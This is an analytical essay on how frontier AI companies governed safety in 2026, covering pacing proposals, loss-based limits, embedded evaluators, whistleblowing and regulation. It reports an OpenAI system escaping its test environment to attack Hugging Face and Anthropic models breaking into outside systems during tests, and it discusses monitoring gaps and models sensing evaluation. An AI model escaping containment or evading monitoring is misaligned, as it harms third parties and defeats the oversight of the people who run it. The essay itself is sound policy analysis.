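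The old promise could have stopped Anthropic against its leaders' wishes, but the new one lets them judge whether the company is ahead of its competitors and whether the danger is high. A rock dust rule that applied only when managers thought their mine was ahead of its competitors and likely to explode would have protected few miners. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a competitor's carelessly built AI model could harm everyone, whereas an explosion at a competitor's mine could not have reached Upper Big Branch. An AI company therefore has a reason to care who is ahead that a coal company does not.

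### Scoring the White House commitments

AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House before most of these frameworks existed. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities or runs a programme to detect insider threats. They searched the companies' publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a company a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence.

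OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over half.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, though the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the 16 companies also develop few models of their own. The method could also produce scores that were too high. Because the researchers excluded news reports, OpenAI's reported failure to give its Superalignment team the promised computing power could not lower its score.

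None of the eight commitments concerned the speed of development, so a company could have received a perfect score no matter how quickly it released models.

### What employees asked for in July 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to make it possible to slow down later, but did not ask any company to do so now.

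The signatories said they had turned to the government because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But some of them, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, were not in the position of Dean Jones at Upper Big Branch, who risked his job by stopping work. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

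### OpenAI's pause in August

That same month, an OpenAI system taking an internal cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment and attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to find out, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had monitoring tools that could have detected the behaviour but had not used them in the test because it had underestimated the system.

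On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason besides the attack, which was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, not only before release, so the company was partly following its own written rule when it paused.

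刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI had since resumed some of this training, but its largest planned run was still on hold. It also extended its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and estimated that the monitoring would take about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

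OpenAI took these costly measures at a bad time. According to 刘, its revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, which disappointed investors because Anthropic was growing much faster. But sceptics pointed out that outsiders could not check whether the new safeguards worked, or tell a pause for safety from a training run that had gone badly. Some expected other companies to use the same excuse.

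The pause did not keep GPT-6 Astra from customers for long. In August, Altman had said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by 11 September the company had launched Astra, and that demand was so heavy it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Altman had just told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

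### Nine hours on 12 September

At 10 a.m. Eastern time the next day, a Saturday, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) recorded the reactions in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed working through.

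In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He wrote that since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought the attack on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic if the AI agents involved had been more capable. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

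He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Under his three-step plan, each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The first step was the only one Anthropic promised to take alone. He also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

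Altman promised to admit evaluators too. In the posts Berkowitz quotes, Musk and Hassabis didn't name any step their own companies would take. Hassabis was also in a poor position to promise one, since he no longer ran Google DeepMind.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

In an interview released on the day of the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If that was the reason, OpenAI gave up a great deal of money and attention to keep shareholders from influencing its schedule. But OpenAI had just lost $12.3 billion in a quarter on revenue of $6.7 billion, so it also had ordinary reasons to wait. This makes the decision weaker evidence of a commitment to safety than it would have been in a good year.

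TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that OpenAI again paused the training of its most powerful models in late September. The following month, Altman described to employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The Information expected him to have trouble getting every developer to agree on one.

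Anthropic's main action came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and a limit on how fast AI could improve itself. He also announced steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for the legislation. The company had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks. The stated purpose was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety projects. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal,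 2026).

This closely resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise not to let training get ahead of its safeguards. The difference is that Amodei chose the delay freely and said that no incident had forced it. Outsiders learned of the November start date only when he said that Anthropic had missed it on purpose. The move of 100 employees is harder to explain as public relations, because it takes scarce people away from work on the next model.

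Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, noted in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of that. The difference roughly indicates how much caution the company thinks it can exercise while its rivals are free to go faster.

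Anthropic had by then gone public, while OpenAI had put off doing so. Parekh wrote that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the delay and the waiting period. The rise does not support the idea that shareholders will punish any delay, though one morning's trading proves little and investors may have liked the prospect of a law that would bind competitors.

### How to measure a slowdown

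A promise to go slower requires a way to measure speed. On 22 November Pachocki proposed a measure based on how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers can take the probability p that the model gave each correct token and average −ln p over many tokens. The result is called the log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

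Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. He suggested that developers commit to common limits based on this and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. He also published OpenAI's figures for 13 models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the post, in which Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures helped competitors see where OpenAI stood.

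The figures show why the leaders were worried. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a model would pass through Pachocki's range in less than seven weeks. A six-week delay now holds back about as much progress on this measure as a ten-month delay did before.

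Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models are equally unsure about a page, each with a total −ln p of 70. If one splits the page into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average −ln p per token is 0.70 and 0.56, so the second looks much closer to any limit. Companies could avoid this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

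Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

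Kaplan also warned that companies could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to recent incidents. Besides loss, he would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

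Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since a careless comparison of losses would count against it. But OpenAI's conduct supports Kaplan's main objection. The training it paused in August was reinforcement learning, so the pause would not appear in the measure its chief scientist proposed three months later.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, assessed limits on how well models may predict text (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). They thought such limits would be good but weaker than other proposals, partly because companies could game them. For instance, a developer could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z, and it would predict ordinary text worse than it otherwise could.

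*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting research on making AI models more capable, rather than limiting the capabilities themselves. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then shift computing power from capability research to safety research and serving customers. In one example, the share for capability research falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI progress by a year. The disclosures would be useful even without a cap, because they would supply the figures on safety spending that companies now withhold.

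### Does slowing down alone hand over the lead?

The leaders' main defence for not doing more is that if a careful company slows down alone, a less careful one will take its place. Anthropic used this argument to justify its revised policy in February, and the employees made a version of it in July. If the argument is right, a company can sincerely want a slowdown and still keep racing until others agree to stop.

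The defence applies much better to long delays by a leader than to short ones. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival will not slow down. After a six-week delay, the company is still about two and a half months ahead and has had six more weeks for safety work. After a six-month delay, it is two months behind. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, but also that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little advantage. Anthropic appears to have been in the lead that autumn, which was one of its two conditions for a delay.

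The argument also assumes that the company making it is more careful than the others. Every frontier company can claim this, but they cannot all be right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic's example can improve other companies' practices but thinks its standards are still far too low to justify racing for the lead. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

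Many useful steps do not put a company's position at much risk.

| Action | Can one company do it alone? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Admit outside evaluators | Yes | Anthropic had begun, and OpenAI had said it would |
| Publish measures of progress | Yes, at some cost | OpenAI and Anthropic had published pretraining losses |
| Wait before using a new model to build the next | Yes, for a short time | Anthropic had set a 14-day wait |
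| Delay a training run by weeks | Yes, especially with a lead | OpenAI had paused twice, and Anthropic was delaying one |
| Observe a common limit on capability | No | Pachocki had proposed one |
| Slow the whole field by a year or more | No, and it may need China | Amodei had called for government help |

Some coordination between competitors may break antitrust law, a concern oil executives also raised after Deepwater Horizon. Amodei says such steps will need government support. According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. His statement weakens the use of antitrust law as a defence for OpenAI.

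America's nuclear utilities acted together after Three Mile Island, but this was easier for them than it would be for AI companies. Most utilities had a local monopoly, so one that shut down a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to another, whereas AI companies can lose customers to competitors within days.

Berkowitz reported that on the night Amodei's first essay appeared, the former Trump administration official David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. Sacks wrote that if they did not, it would show that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they govern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell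 shares when its chief executive proposed regulating the speed of development.

The details of Amodei's proposal fit Sacks's suspicion only partly. Companies seeking favourable rules usually want one national law that overrides stricter state laws and protects them from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Still, Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. An executive could support Amodei's plan out of fear of AI, fear of a ban like the one Sanders wanted, or both.

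Sacks proposed a test, and Anthropic and OpenAI have passed a modest version of it by delaying training without a law or an agreement. Those delays lasted weeks, while Amodei thinks a delay of a year or two would be needed to reduce the risk greatly. The need for rivals to join in is a serious obstacle to a delay that long. But a company can state without their agreement what limit it would observe, what evidence it would accept and which competitors would have to do the same. Pachocki's proposal comes closest to such an offer, but it does not yet commit OpenAI to stop at any particular number.

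## Outside evaluators and internal dissent at AI companies

Anthropic delayed its next model in November because its chief executive chose to. If he had wanted to go ahead against his safety staff's advice, someone else would have needed enough information to object and enough authority to make him wait. The rig crew at Macondo and the quality inspectors at Boeing had the authority but not the information. In their safety frameworks, AI companies set out who has authority over a release, and since September two of them have begun to let outsiders see some of the information.

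### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's staff test a new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges how dangerous the model is and how much risk remains after safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's recommendation or decide without the group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that leadership "is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports from the leaders and reverse their decisions.

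The Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the advisory group. OpenAI could reply that somebody has to weigh a model's risks against its benefits, and that a group responsible only for safety might approve very little. Hopkins's advice to oil companies suggests a compromise in which every rejected recommendation would go automatically to the board's committee, with the group's reasons attached. The leaders could still overrule their advisers, but the objection would reach the committee, whereas the engineers' objection before the Challenger launch never reached the most senior managers.

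Under the rules that Stelling and colleagues assessed, which predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its policy, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together. They read reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, then shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The officer's duties included making sure that the policy had enough resources, a power that nobody in charge of process safety had at Texas City. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who then both helped lead the company's research and helped judge when it had become too dangerous.

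Google DeepMind discloses the least. An earlier version of its framework named three internal councils that could review its safety decisions, but the next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute found it unclear who besides the company's executives could halt a release. It recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits.

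### Leadership tone, risk culture and speaking up

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. On governance, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. Three of the governance criteria resemble what safety researchers ask about in mines and factories.

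| Criterion | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders express a commitment to managing risk | Anthropic, xAI, Amazon and G42, 50% | Google DeepMind and Meta, 10% |
| Attention to risk is part of daily work | Nvidia, 75%; Anthropic and xAI, 50% | Eight of the 12 companies, 10% or less |
| Staff can raise concerns safely | Anthropic and G42, 90%; Microsoft and xAI, 75% | OpenAI, 25%; most others, 10% or less |

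Nvidia, which makes AI chips, scored well on daily work because it promised regular safety drills and interviews where engineers could describe early signs of risk. Anthropic promised staff protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise in its framework not to retaliate.

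These scores measure espoused commitment. xAI earned 50% for leadership tone partly because it wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security", yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Massey's S-1 manual might also have scored well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice can be better or worse than its documents. The Future of Life Institute also looked at conduct. It thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

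The low scores on governance are harder to excuse than those on measuring AI's dangers, because banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades and AI companies do not need to invent them. A company that copied the best governance provision from each of the 12 frameworks would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

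### Why evaluators want to work inside

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Until then, outside testers had usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In June, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a remote connection. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

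Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators who test only finished models start too late. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the model could do serious damage during that time. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an evaluator who saw only finished models could not have prevented the attack.

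Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). By mid-October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, although the company can remove confidential details (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

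Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. METR seems a better fit for the role than Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and is making a large investment alongside Anthropic.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
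|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid, with no published results on internal-only models |

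Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

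Apollo Research can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells an assessor that managers ignored an alarm, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and no record of the alarm is available, the assessor can say publicly that OpenAI declined and that this limited the report, but not what the engineer said.

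Internal messages would help in such a case. Much of what the public knows about the decisions at Macondo comes from emails, which an assessor limited to test results and technical documents would not have seen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had made them voluntarily, and he thought the assessors were credible. But he concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. He was also unsure how independent Goodfire's part was, because it looked like contract work for OpenAI.

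OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI's agreements may therefore be a first step, which outsiders can check by comparing their terms with those for 2027.

Under its terms, Transluce's complete, unredacted findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse a release decision. Transluce can also take complaints about access to the committee. OpenAI's directors will therefore have a report that the executives did not write, unlike the summaries that reached John Browne at BP.

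The evaluators cannot stop a release at either company. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She would require companies to fix the faults evaluators find and would set up ways to tell outsiders about failed tests. American nuclear inspectors have this kind of support from an insurer and a regulator. An AI evaluator depends mostly on publicity, and the company can redact part of the report.

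### What METR found at Anthropic

In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models as of mid-July. It rated the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The evaluators did not yet have employee-like access, but they could read Anthropic's internal version of the report.

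The outside evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Like a refinery that stores very little fuel, a company whose models have limited capabilities can be safe with poor monitoring, but it needs better monitoring before its models become more capable.

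Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but it let METR publish it without redactions or changes to its conclusions. That is some evidence that the company can tolerate unwelcome findings.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

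METR learned more as its access grew, but it could publish less of the evidence. Other researchers cannot check its reasoning on the redacted points. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It is also harder to dismiss as a friendly reviewer because it had concluded that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk was very low.

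Preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which the models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

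Anthropic has also published bad news of its own accord, but the failure it reported involved a safeguard against one of the dangers Amodei warns about most. Its August risk report, the source for The Next Web's headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, disclosed that the problem had lasted 11 months.

### Resignations and dismissals

Jacob Coxon, who had researched AI model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

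Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more worried. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan adds that when these models depart from those intentions, the consequences can be worse.

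Hubinger and Marks made these statements while working for Anthropic, which suggests that its staff can speak fairly openly. Few of Massey's foremen could have spoken as openly about their mine. But Hubinger and Marks were both senior, so their example is weaker evidence about junior staff.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of what the company knew about its models and what it told the public. But outsiders can't easily check his judgement of the whole culture or OpenAI's equally general reply.

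On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

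OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what the three had disclosed. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to inform outsiders can easily cross an unclear line on confidential information. An independent person with access to the messages might settle the matter. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

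The researchers feared that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal had discouraged others from disagreeing openly. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the rules, because colleagues do not know which message Korbak was fired for. The approved lists that OpenAI introduced five weeks later might help a little. Most employees are not on the lists, but those who are know they may talk to the assessors.

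### Whether worried researchers should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon had earlier asked researchers at these companies to consider whether to stay quiet or call for different conditions.

Employees who leave deprive the company of scarce labour and can speak more freely, but their departure may not slow the industry if they join a competitor, as Jan Leike did.

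The usual argument for staying, which Coxon described at Anthropic, is that somebody will build this technology, so careful people had better be there when it happens. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the members of an organisation who care most about its quality are often the first to leave when it declines, even though they would have complained most effectively. Outside evaluators make this loss more serious. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", which they cannot do after they leave.

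Staying achieves little if a researcher has no way to affect decisions. If Marks is right that senior staff are the most worried, Anthropic already has many worried people near the top, and it was still racing when Coxon left. A researcher who can delay a training run or brief an evaluator has a stronger reason to stay than one who can only object in meetings. Hirschman observed that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. Researchers who jointly stated what would make them resign might therefore have more influence than if they left one at a time.

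### What European and Californian law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

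The code covers several mechanisms that BP lacked. Signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level, from the board to the teams that build the models. They must also give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not set a minimum amount of computing power, which OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had trouble getting.

Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. Like Zohar's safety climate questionnaires, such surveys can cover only the risks that employees know about. Companies should also tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities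 information about systemic risks.

California's SB 53 barely addresses resources or risk culture. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including the internal governance that will ensure they follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every 20 minutes. A company can also reduce its exposure to fines by making fewer or weaker commitments in its framework.

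The law also forbids these companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Federal prosecutors failed to convict Don Blankenship of lying about safety. California would face a similar difficulty, because the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely overrates the company's safeguards could use this defence only if the belief was also reasonable.

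SB 53 is more detailed on whistleblowers. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. The law also protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

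That list does not include outside evaluators. An employee who tells METR about a danger therefore has to rely for protection on the company's agreement with METR or on other employment law, even if the evaluator works in the company's offices.
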